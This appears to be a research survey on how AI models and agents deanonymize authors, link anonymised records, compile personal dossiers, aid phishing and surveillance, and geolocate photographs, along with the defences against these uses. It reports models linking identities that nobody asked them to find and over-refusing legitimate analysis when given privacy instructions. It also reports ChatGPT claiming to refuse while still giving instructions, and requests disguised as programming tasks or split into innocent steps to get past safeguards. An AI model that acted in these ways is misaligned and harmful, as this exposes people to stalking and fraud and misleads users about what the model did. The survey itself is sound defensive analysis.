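The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which answers were right. In the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated as high or very high confidence. An attacker could therefore use the ratings to discard most mistakes without knowing any of the answers. These figures again come from a test in which every target had a page to find. By the formula above, precision would fall if most targets had left little trace online.

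The subjects were also unusually public. They included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications often point to one person, while many actors share each film credit.

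#### Searching or remembering

Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, would still have made roughly half of their correct identifications if a defender had hidden all the evidence on the web.

One objection to the earlier results is that a model might have memorised who wrote what, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most models' training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning improved the results, so memory alone cannot explain them. They add that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data, and that people are still exposed if a model identifies them from memory.

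The first reply is weaker than it looks, because longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers. The third reply is right about the harm, but if memory explained the success, the attack would work less well on sites that developers left out of the training data.

Newer evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), in which researchers gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 55.5% of peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, correctly attributed 48.8%. The models also did well on private collections whose authorship had never been public, so they could not have memorised the answers, though they may have known the authors' other writing. Longer texts were easier to attribute. In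 a separate set of public reviews, the models correctly attributed only 1% to 4% of those a detector had flagged as AI-written, presumably because little of the reviewer's own writing remained.

### Linking that nobody asked for

A model may also connect a record with a person when the user only wanted help with an analysis. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, built a test called InferLink to measure this. They first repeated the Netflix attack with agents that had plain-language instructions and could run code but not search the web. The agents had to find a subscriber's record among 1,000, far fewer than in the original attack. In the hardest version, the agents knew only two of the subscriber's ratings, which could be off by a star, and their dates, which could be off by up to three weeks.

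GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the original algorithm. This slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the algorithm allowed for date errors of only two weeks, and it reached 60.2% when allowed three. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely from sample to sample. With eight ratings, both models and the algorithm were right at least 97% of the time. The larger change is in the skill required, since the agents needed only a general description of what to compare, while Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a scoring method.

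Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. The agent identified ten people for whom the researchers could find supporting public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so ten in 40 is not a typical rate. Old searches about illness, debt or family trouble could now be linked to those ten people by name.

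The InferLink test used 60 pairs of small tables. In each pair, one table was anonymised, the other gave identities, and exactly one person appeared in both. In the innocent version, the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more over the years. Claude 4.5 still picked out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of data. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50%, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%.

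Each question required both tables, so matching records between them was a natural way to start. But GPT-5 scored between 0.82 and 0.92 out of 1 for completing these tasks while rarely identifying anyone, which suggests that most of the linking was unnecessary. A company that shares anonymised records with an honest analyst may now have to worry that the analyst's software will identify people without being asked.

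An instruction to protect privacy prevented most linking of pseudonymous material to named people. Claude 4.5's unrequested linking fell from 77% to 7%, while its task score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When users asked for a particular person's record, the same instruction cut linking from 98% to 3% but halved the task score, because the model also refused legitimate work.

Wen and Li tried a similar instruction on 143 of their interviews, and average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. The first figure is high because they had chosen interviews that at least one configuration could identify. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the right person in its search results, so anyone who could read the search history would have the name. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described distinguishing details. A hostile user would leave the instruction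 out, so it protects people mainly from accidental identification.

### Rewriting text before publication

A publisher can instead try to remove the clues. The usual tools find and mask names, email addresses, dates and similar items. They miss combinations of ordinary facts, such as a job, a project and the years someone spent on it.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared several anonymization methods on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They had three models with web search try to identify the interviewee from each rewritten version. To measure what a researcher could still learn, they counted the surviving pairs of facts that linked an interviewee's background to something the interviewee had said.

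| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a fixed list of attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the new method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the particular interviewee, beyond a standard list such as age, occupation and place of birth. It masks the passages that contain them and drafts several replacements. Another model then tries to infer the hidden details from each draft, and AURA keeps the draft that reveals least, or the more informative one if there is a tie. When Li and colleagues restricted AURA to the standard list, it protected people no better than the older rewriting method, so most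 of the extra protection came from searching for clues specific to the person.

The random word changes in the last row come from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any output can reveal about its input. At the strictest setting, the method destroyed everything the researchers wanted to keep. AURA guarantees no such limit, and Li and colleagues say their results do not establish protection against future models. GPT-5.1 identified 26 of the masked interviews, and the later GPT-5.4-mini identified 40.

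Other tests also found that light editing is weak protection. On Wen and Li's 143 artificial interviews, masking names and similar items lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the subjects. Paraphrasing the masked text as well brought the average down to 45.9%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) suggests that paraphrasing falls short because it often preserves an author's sentence structure and phrasing. Rewriting guided by a list of the revealing features worked better. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools and found that tools that look for names and similar items often perform poorly in Spanish and Chinese, while those built on language models transfer well across languages.

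Wen and Li also replaced true details with plausible false ones, which cut accuracy to 34.2%. Some models detected the contradictions but discounted them as transcription errors. False details also make an interview less useful for research, and they may lead an attacker to someone else who fits them.

Forum users have no publisher to rewrite their posts. Lermen and colleagues advise them to ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are and, if so, to assume that a model could too. But the details that identify people are often what make their posts worth reading. Lermen and colleagues also want platforms to limit bulk downloads and detect automated collection, which would make new posts harder to collect but do little to protect old ones. The Reddit comments they used in their test that split accounts by date came from archives that anyone can already download.

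## Scattered web traces assembled into personal dossiers

When someone already knows a person's name, the hard part is finding other information about them, such as old posts, a relative's photographs or an entry in a public register, and working out what it implies when combined. Private investigators charge by the hour for this work, so investigating most people was never worth the price.

Paleka and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR, measured how much AI agents have cut the cost of assembling scattered web traces into personal dossiers. Their paper of 1 December 2026 describes an agent that researches a named person and writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online.

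### Volunteers who agreed to an investigation

The agent wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers, who could confirm whether the results were accurate. Researchers who traced Anthropic's redacted interviews could not confirm their answers this way.

Antipov (2026) covered the study for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. About 140 people volunteered, and 89 of them read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. For each person, the agent started with a name and enough other details to rule out namesakes. It then searched, compared sources and tested hypotheses with almost no human help. It could use social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, but not closed government or company systems.

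Some of those databases let anyone search data from past leaks. An investigator may therefore count them as open sources, but the people whose details they hold never chose to publish that information. Data from an old breach can connect otherwise unconnected facts that a person did publish.

Besides searching the web, the agent guessed the names of subdomains (sections of a website with their own addresses), which can turn up pages that no search engine lists. It also inferred people's time zones from Git commits, the dated records of each change to a programmer's code. Put in date order, those time zones can turn a log of programming work into a rough record of when the programmer travelled.

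The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100. Volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact they thought was extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Twenty-seven percent thought disclosure of the material could seriously harm them.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to compile a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The researchers later hired investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, so 30 hours would cost $2,160, or about 22 times as much as the dossier. But the volunteers were not investigators and may have overestimated the work needed to find facts that surprised them. People willing to let a machine investigate them may also have less to hide than most, in which case the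 study understates the harm.

### Facts that nobody published

The findings that unsettled people most were often inferences. One volunteer's family used an email domain of two letters and a number. The agent read the letters as an abbreviation of a street name and the number as the house number, which gave it the home address. The volunteer said, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". Two letters could stand for thousands of streets across a country, but very few in one village.

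Another dossier gave the dates of two of the volunteer's relationships. One lasted from 2017 to 2019, and the other, with the volunteer's current partner, may also have begun in 2017. Each set of dates is unremarkable, but together they suggest an affair. The volunteer confirmed the finding and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden".

A third volunteer had not expected the agent to name their father, a colonel, "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly". Someone else may have posted it. Antipov notes that some of the unexpected findings came from material that volunteers' relatives or acquaintances had left online. People cannot prevent that kind of exposure by being careful about their own posts or by deleting them.

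*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example of how one harmless post can make the masking in another much less useful. Someone posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a computer security conference, with the identifying details masked. In another post on the same platform, they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays the city they posted from. An agent looks up the city and finds that it has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers shows the order of the authors' names and their affiliations, which let the agent discard every paper from anywhere else.

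A human investigator could follow any of these steps. The bottleneck was suspecting that two particular facts belonged together. A dossier with 200 facts contains 19,900 pairs, and few clients would pay someone by the hour to look for a connection in each one. An agent can check many more pairs than a person can, though it doesn't need to check them all.

### Three investigators and 88 questions

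Volunteers' guesses about human labour are a weak baseline, so the researchers also hired three professional investigators. They gave the investigators and the agent the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering their family ties, romantic relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours and $284 on each investigation and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16 and answered 78% correctly with an average budget of $70.

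The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures. Because the condition is *s* × *v* > *c*, the break-even gain is the cost divided by the success rate.

| | Cost per person | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer | Break-even gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 | $516 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 | $29 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 | $90 |

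Suppose an attacker needs one fact about each target, and that human investigators and the agent would each find it as often as they answered questions. With human investigators, the scheme breaks even only if the fact is worth at least $516. With the cheaper agent, the fact needs to be worth only $29. The agent's larger budget costs $54 more and raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the fact would bring in more than about $235. An attacker working through a long list of ordinary people would therefore use the smaller budget and save the larger one for richer targets.

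Attackers won't always make money from the facts they find. If only one in 20 victims paid, an attacker with a 55% success rate would have to gain about $10,300 from each paying victim to break even using investigators, or $580 using the agent. The agent would still be 18 times cheaper, but many people would again be too poor to be worth targeting. The $16 also presumably excludes the one-time work of building the agent.

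The comparison put the investigators at some disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources, as they might in their normal work. With those methods they would probably have answered more questions, but each investigation would also have cost more because interviews and visits take time. The investigators also had AI services, so the study does not simply compare people with AI. It suggests that most of the cost of online research now lies in paying a person to direct the work.

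Seven people are also a small sample. A score of 55% on 88 independent questions would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the real margin is probably wider because questions about the same person are not independent. The agent and the investigators may have been less evenly matched than their scores were. An error of that size would matter little compared with an 18-fold difference in cost. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

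### Mistakes in a convincing document

Almost 97% of the participants found at least one mistake in their dossiers. When the researchers checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, they found that about 3% of the claims were false and could not determine whether another 2% were true. These results are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, a document with 115 independent claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. A 12,800-word dossier with one claim every 40 words would contain 320 claims, about ten of them false.

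Some mistakes were harmless, such as when the agent thought a pet cat's Facebook page was the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it cast doubt on the volunteer's professional achievements without good reason. The 3% figure covers all kinds of claims, and inferences about affairs or hidden relatives are probably wrong more often than statements about where someone works.

The volunteers could spot these errors because they were reading about themselves, but an employer or a suspicious partner usually cannot. They might check a few claims, find them correct, and trust the rest. The subject may never see the dossier and so never be able to object. In the attacks on pseudonymous accounts, a wrong match produces a story about the wrong person, and checking that story may expose the mistake. A false claim in a dossier is harder to notice because nearly everything around it is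 true.

Low prices make this worse. When an investigation cost thousands of dollars, the client usually had a specific reason for it and could question the investigator about doubtful claims. At $16 or even $100, a landlord could order a dossier on every applicant and skim the results. A thousand dossiers with ten false claims each would contain 10,000 in total, and the landlord might reject people because of them without saying why. Blackmailers can also use errors, since a false accusation that looks well documented may frighten someone as much as a true one.

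### Fraud written for one person

Herley described how each additional victim adds to the cost of an attack that requires knowledge of the victim. This used to limit personalised fraud such as spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to its recipient. Language models first cut the cost of writing the messages, and agents later became able to do much of the research.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises some earlier experiments. In one, researchers got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write spear-phishing messages for 600 members of the British Parliament, using prompts that bypassed the models' safeguards. The work covered both reconnaissance, which meant selecting victims from a large pool, and writing messages based on what was known about each one. In another study, of 9,000 people at a large university, emails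 sent from inside the organisation were as effective when a model wrote them as when communications professionals did. The attacker's gain was no longer having to employ those professionals.

Defences that work on one version of a message may also fail when it is reworded. The same summary describes research in which agents rephrased spear-phishing emails, and neither email applications' built-in detectors nor detectors based on language models gave sufficient protection against the new versions.

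*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model had written from public social media data. One group of participants rated these emails, while another group with similar knowledge of phishing rated examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. The model's emails had an average realism rating of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for the industry examples. Participants also found the model's emails well personalised, naturally worded and not very suspicious.

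These ratings are weaker evidence than the university study because they don't show how many people would have clicked a link or handed over a password. The two sets of emails also differed in more than personalisation, so the model's fluency may explain part of the difference. Still, a fraudster would want a dossier to produce emails that are highly personalised and raise little suspicion.

Most of the work in a romance scam comes after the first message. The fraudster pretends to fall in love with the victim and keeps up the conversation until the victim trusts them enough to send money. Criminal groups run scam centres where people do this all day. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compared the cost of that labour with the cost of running AI agents in a synthetic online environment. Very small models could not run the scam alone, and frontier models' safeguards blocked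 it. Mid-sized open-weight models were capable and easy to misuse, and they cut the cost by more than 90%.

If a scam costs a tenth as much to run, it breaks even when the average target yields a tenth as much. This assumes that an agent persuades people as often as a human scammer does, which researchers cannot establish in a synthetic environment. Cheaper conversation also doesn't help a criminal move stolen money out of a bank's reach. If agents take over both the research and the conversation, moving the money may become the bottleneck in this kind of fraud, as Herley argued it already was for stolen passwords.

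### Governments and whole populations

A government could always afford to investigate almost any individual, but not everyone. At four hours per person, investigating a city of a million people would keep about 2,000 investigators busy for a year and cost $284 million at the prices in Paleka and colleagues' comparison. The cheaper version of the agent would cost $16 million and need hardly any investigators, so the government would have to persuade or compel far fewer people to take part.

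Paleka and colleagues conclude that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and other actors unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Their experiment supports the part of this claim that concerns cost. There is much less evidence about what governments actually do. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data, and that their systems can probably map relationships, analyse sentiment, predict movements and pick out targets. But the agencies work almost entirely in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often they do any of this or how well it works. The UK government continues to exempt intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

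One better-documented case came to light because the operators used a commercial chatbot. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts how, in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. They had also asked it to draft sales material and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. The organisers had posted these publicly because they wanted people to come. The operators' requests for help with the code suggest that they were short of programming skill or time, though they might have managed without ChatGPT.

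Governments can combine public posts with records they buy. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines a future in which American federal agencies match protesters' accounts to commercial datasets that the agencies can legally buy. A protester who once connected a TikTok account to a shop for a discount would already have tied that account to a real name, and perhaps to a home address.

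The errors matter more when the reader of a dossier has police powers. Hussain cites reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform checks people for behaviour the authorities associate with unrest, and that officials have sometimes intervened based on uncertain predictions. The platform links government identity cards to people's physical characteristics, so it does not depend on public traces. With agents that compile dossiers, other governments could generate similar suspicions, plausible but partly false, without a national surveillance network.

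### Which requests models refuse

A private investigator can turn away a client who seems to be a stalker. Developers try to build similar judgment into their models, but many people have legitimate reasons to research a named person, including journalists, people tracing lost relatives and people checking what strangers could learn about them. A request to run a romance scam is much easier to recognise as harmful, which may be why frontier models' safeguards held in Francis and colleagues' test.

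Results from a project by Yaosheng Xu of Purdue University fit this explanation. Hall (2026), in *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program*, reports that Xu wrote 18 requests covering six ways of harming a particular person, such as smear campaigns, and tried them on 20 models. The models refused 84% of the time over nearly 3,000 tests. They refused only about half of direct requests for help unmasking someone or inferring private details, but almost all direct requests for the other harms. Each category's result probably rests on only a few requests, so the exact share may not mean much, but the gap between the categories is wide enough to take seriously.

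Xu also disguised the requests as business documents or routine programming tasks. The programming disguise made refusals much rarer, and the weaker models then complied most of the time. Someone who wants many dossiers would have reason to write software for the job anyway, so this disguise would take little extra effort.

Hussain looked more closely at a single system, the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, and reviewed every response by hand. The 110 requests ranged from planning camera networks to profiling and locating individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used jailbreaks, wording meant to get around safeguards. The two sets described different tasks, so the difference does not measure how much the jailbreaks helped. ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing but still supplied detailed instructions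 or working code.

Hussain developed the requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT and warns that they are not a representative sample. The results show what a user could get a free chatbot to produce, but not how much the chatbot adds to what a programmer could find in manuals. Some of the tasks, such as building a facial recognition system for several cameras, are ordinary engineering work that a developer might reasonably allow.

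Someone could also get around stricter refusals by dividing the work on a dossier into innocent-looking steps, such as finding an employer's website or putting dates in order. A provider that monitors use across many requests might notice a customer who investigates thousands of strangers, but it would have much more trouble noticing one who investigates only a former partner. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on a private computer.

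## Ordinary photographs used to find where someone is

A phone can store its coordinates in a photograph's metadata, so the usual privacy advice has been to delete the metadata before posting. That was enough for most people, because finding a place from the picture alone took expertise and hours of work.

Some stalkers worked out locations from photographs themselves. In a case reported in 2019, one traced the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through reflections in her eyes. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) staged 46 similar pictures, which show the surroundings mainly as reflections in car bodies, windows and other surfaces. OpenAI's o3 model estimated where these pictures were taken with a median error of 4.7 km.

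### How a model gets from a picture to a place

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, use much the same clues as a well-travelled person to work out where a photograph was taken. Luo and colleagues sorted the clues that three models listed in 596 answers naming the right metropolitan area. The most common kinds included architecture, plants, light, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins.

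Few of these clues identify a place alone, but together they narrow the search quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture could come from any of 10,000 towns. The language on a sign fits one town in 20, which leaves 500. The trees fit a fifth of those, leaving 100, and the design of the bins fits one in 50 of those, leaving two. Real clues usually rule out fewer towns than this because they overlap. Language and vegetation, for example, both depend on the region.

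A single small detail can also reveal where a photograph was taken. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene that can be identified as Cambodia from a small floor sign in Khmer script, which the photographer might never have noticed.

Models are much better at naming countries than streets. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Google Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move. The five models best at naming places got the country right in 82% to 89% of cases and the street in 27% to 45%. Only 11 questions asked for a street, so these models each got three to five streets right.

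Web search can help with the last steps, because a model can look up a shop's name or compare a building with pictures online. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that submits the picture, or cropped parts of it, to image search engines and reads the pages they return. With this evidence, the agent answered "unknown" less than half as often. Luo and colleagues found that search and zoom tools cut o3's median error on 50 American street scenes from 6.4 km to 1.1 km.

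Other models used search badly. When Mao and colleagues allowed searching, scores rose for seven of 13 models on one set of locations and for only four on another. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score on the first set because it no longer declined to guess. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its limited number of steps on searches and scored zero on all 42 locations.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did better on those 42 locations when it had to stay in one spot and could only turn the camera than when it could move around. An attacker with a photograph is also limited to one spot, but cannot turn the camera.

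The text posted with a photograph can also help a model find where it was taken. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested models on Korean street views with and without captions. Captions that gave clues to the location raised accuracy substantially, and the input affected precision more than the model's size or design did.

### From specialised tools to general chatbots

Researchers have been building software to work out where a photograph was taken since at least 2008. Some systems divide the globe into cells and learn to assign each picture to one. Others search a large collection of pictures with known locations for the closest match. Both need a lot of labelled data and someone who can run the software, whereas a chatbot user only has to upload a picture and ask where it was taken.

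OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and users soon shared examples of it identifying where their photographs were taken. According to *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the release led researchers to test whether such models could do the same with highly private pictures, and o3 was far more accurate than non-experts.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that much of specialised tools' apparent lead over general models on the standard tests came from recognising the photographer. In one widely used set of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 75% of the test images came from people whose other pictures were in the tools' reference data. One person's pictures tend to share a camera, habits and places. When the researchers removed those people's pictures from the reference data, the best specialised tool, GeoRanker,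 fell behind two general models. The table gives the share of 4,536 photographs that each system placed within a given distance of the true location.

| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRanker, original database | 33% | 43% | 54% | 70% |
| GeoRanker, photographers removed | 12% | 24% | 38% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 41% | 55% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 29% | 40% | 56% |

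The original database also contained 467 of the test images, which explains some of GeoRanker's fall. The general models may also have seen these old Flickr pictures in training, but they placed fewer than 1% of them within ten metres of the true location, which suggests that they rarely recalled stored coordinates.

The photographer effect, which makes a benchmark less reliable, would be useful to an attacker. If someone posted pictures with their locations for years and then stopped sharing the locations, the old pictures may help an attacker work out where the new ones were taken.

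### Tests on everyday pictures

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published on 25 February 2026, warns that most people don't know a widely available AI tool can work out where their photographs were taken without using GPS data. The report came from the charity's project with three universities, funded by the UK AI Security Institute.

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of pictures in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. They removed the metadata and asked each model for a "speculative guess" at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact location. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of where they were taken. It placed 23% and 19% of the pictures in two Flickr sets within 1 km, and only 12% of random street views within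 100 km.

About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained text, which probably explains much of the difference. Every model's score on that set is a whole percentage, which would be unlikely if all 1,000 pictures had been used. The scores may be based on only about 100, in which case the margin of error is around ten percentage points. The result still suggests that the pictures people like to post are easier to locate than pictures of random stretches of road.

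Luo and colleagues ran a test closer to the situation of someone at risk. They took 500 pictures in six parts of California, including selfies and views of private homes, and compared models with 268 people who had little or no experience of geolocation but could search the internet. The last column uses California privacy law's threshold for a precise location, 1,850 feet (564 metres).

| | Pictures answered | Median error | Within 564 m, of all pictures |
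|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| o3, without tools | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 9.6 km | 4.9% |

GPT-4o has the best median only because it answered so few pictures, presumably the easy ones. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts unanswered pictures as failures. By that measure, the three strongest models were two to three times as likely as an ordinary person to find the immediate area, though they missed it more than 80% of the time.

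Experts are much harder to beat. Mao and colleagues used 42 rounds from the world championship finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street scene and mark it on a map. A guess that is *d* kilometres off earns

*S* = 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492)

The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to missing by 70 km every time. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 km. Without the option to move, it scored 4,646, equivalent to about 110 km. The players had only a minute per round, but they had a map, and counting only the better of their two guesses raised their average.

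Players below that level do far worse. In *GeoAgent* (2026), the best of a group of beginner and intermediate players missed by 1,720 km on average and named the right country 47% of the time. The small, fast models GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash easily beat that player. Attackers with no skill of their own therefore gain the most from these models.

### Matching rooms to property listings

Most of these clues are outdoors. A picture of a bathroom may show no sign, plant or street, so a general model has little to reason from. Raven (called GeoSpy until April 2026), a product of the American company Graylark Technologies, instead compares the room with photographs of property. Antipov described it in October 2026.

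The user uploads a picture and chooses a supported city. Raven then compares features such as the floor plan, tiles, cabinets, plumbing and windows with property photographs, and returns a ranked list of addresses. It can match pictures taken from different angles and on different dates. Graylark warns that the similarity score is not the probability of a correct match and that a person must check the results. The feature is still in beta.

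In Graylark's demonstrations, Raven matched a picture of a washing machine and dryer from social media to a rental in Charlotte, North Carolina. It matched a picture of a bathroom to a property in Montecito, California, and one of another room to an address in San Francisco. These examples show that such matches are possible, but the company chose them, so they can't be used to estimate how often Raven fails. Graylark's head has said that an earlier version identified the right city about nine times in ten on pictures from the property site Zillow, but that is a much easier task than finding the right home among hundreds of thousands.

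The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office have bought access to GeoSpy, and Miami-Dade has a model trained for its own county. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office said it had used GeoSpy in only a few cases, mostly as an experiment, and that the tool had not led to any significant breakthroughs or arrests.

Raven can only find a home whose interior is in its database. If the home is missing, an investigator who trusts its list of matches may go to a stranger's door. Graylark has not disclosed all the sources of its pictures. Its demonstrations show matches with pictures from Airbnb, Vrbo and Zillow. Airbnb says it doesn't work with Graylark, and both Airbnb and Zillow forbid automated collection. Pictures that an estate agent posted years before a tenant moved in may reveal where the tenant lives.

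### Who is at risk, and who benefits

How accurate a guess must be depends on what the attacker already knows. A violent former partner knows the victim's face, job and habits, so the name of a town may be enough to start looking. An enemy army may need only the district where a soldier took a selfie. A government can find an activist by checking a neighbourhood against its own address records. A stranger who knows nothing about the victim needs the street or the building. Models usually get these wrong, but an agent can find the address from other sources, as in the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues compiled.

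Graylark once let almost anyone use GeoSpy, but restricted access after reports that members of its user community had asked for help stalking women, Antipov writes. Graylark now offers Raven to vetted government, police and corporate customers.

The same ability can help people in danger. Graylark promotes Raven for investigations of human trafficking and exploitation, where a picture of an unknown room may be the only lead. Child-protection investigators face the same problem when they need to find a child shown in an abuse image. Privacy International accepts that geolocation may also help investigative journalists, who use it, for example, to check where a video of an attack was filmed.

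A journalist and a stalker may ask the same question, so a refusal rule could depend on what the picture shows. Luo and colleagues rate pictures of an identifiable person in a public place as the lowest risk, pictures of a private home as higher, and pictures of an identifiable person at a private home as the highest. A model that refused the highest-risk pictures would protect someone hiding from an abuser, but it would also refuse an investigator with a picture of a captive child in an unknown flat. Investigators could get special access, as police do with Raven, but a volunteer or a freelance reporter might not qualify.

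Models from the main developers differ widely in how often they give a location for a photograph. Across Grainge and colleagues' four sets of pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location 61% of the time, largely because it refused. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose version date is two days earlier, always gave one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also answered every time in that study, but it answered only 23% of the time on Luo and colleagues' Californian pictures. Those pictures were more private, and the prompt asked for an address rather than a speculative guess, so either difference could explain Claude's lower rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered for most of the Californian pictures.

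When Luo and colleagues asked the models to list the visual clues before giving an address, GPT-4o answered 74% of the pictures it had previously left unanswered, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85%. Only 12% of GPT-4o's new answers and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4's were within 564 metres of the correct location. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens for harmful requests, consistently labelled the pictures safe. Instructions to protect privacy blocked harmless questions and still let risky ones through.

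An attacker whose request is refused can also switch to an open-weight model, though it will be somewhat less accurate. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% accuracy, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, averaged 35%.

### Deleting metadata, blurring and cropping

Deleting metadata is still worthwhile, since embedded coordinates give an exact position to anyone who opens the file. But it doesn't stop the systems described here, which all work from the visible picture.

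Covering one clue in a photograph makes the location harder to find when that clue is decisive. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, o3 recognised a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou. After the researchers hid the church's steel cross, o3 could identify only the city, using the water and the skyline. In pictures with several good clues, covering one often made little difference. In the invented example above, hiding the bins would leave 100 possible towns, but hiding the trees would leave only ten.

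Cropping has had mixed results. When Mao and colleagues cut off the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. But the models could tilt the camera towards the missing half, so cropping a single photograph may hide where it was taken better than these figures suggest.

Wu and colleagues built a tool, GeoCloak, to remove the clues. It uses one model to find details that reveal the location and another to edit them out, then adds faint distortions designed to mislead models. It repeats this until the first model can no longer identify the location. Across 11 combinations of models and attack methods, the share of pictures placed in the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. Methods that use only distortion left it at 19.7% or more, and people rated their output worse, at about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for GeoCloak. The test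 excluded pictures dominated by a famous landmark, where hiding the location would mean removing the subject.

The user has to give GeoCloak the true location, so they must either trust the company whose model it runs on or run an open model privately. At the strongest setting, the median picture cost $0.32 and took about eight minutes. Someone with 2,000 old pictures online would pay roughly $640 and wait more than 11 days if they processed the pictures one at a time. Roughly one picture in ten might still reveal the city.

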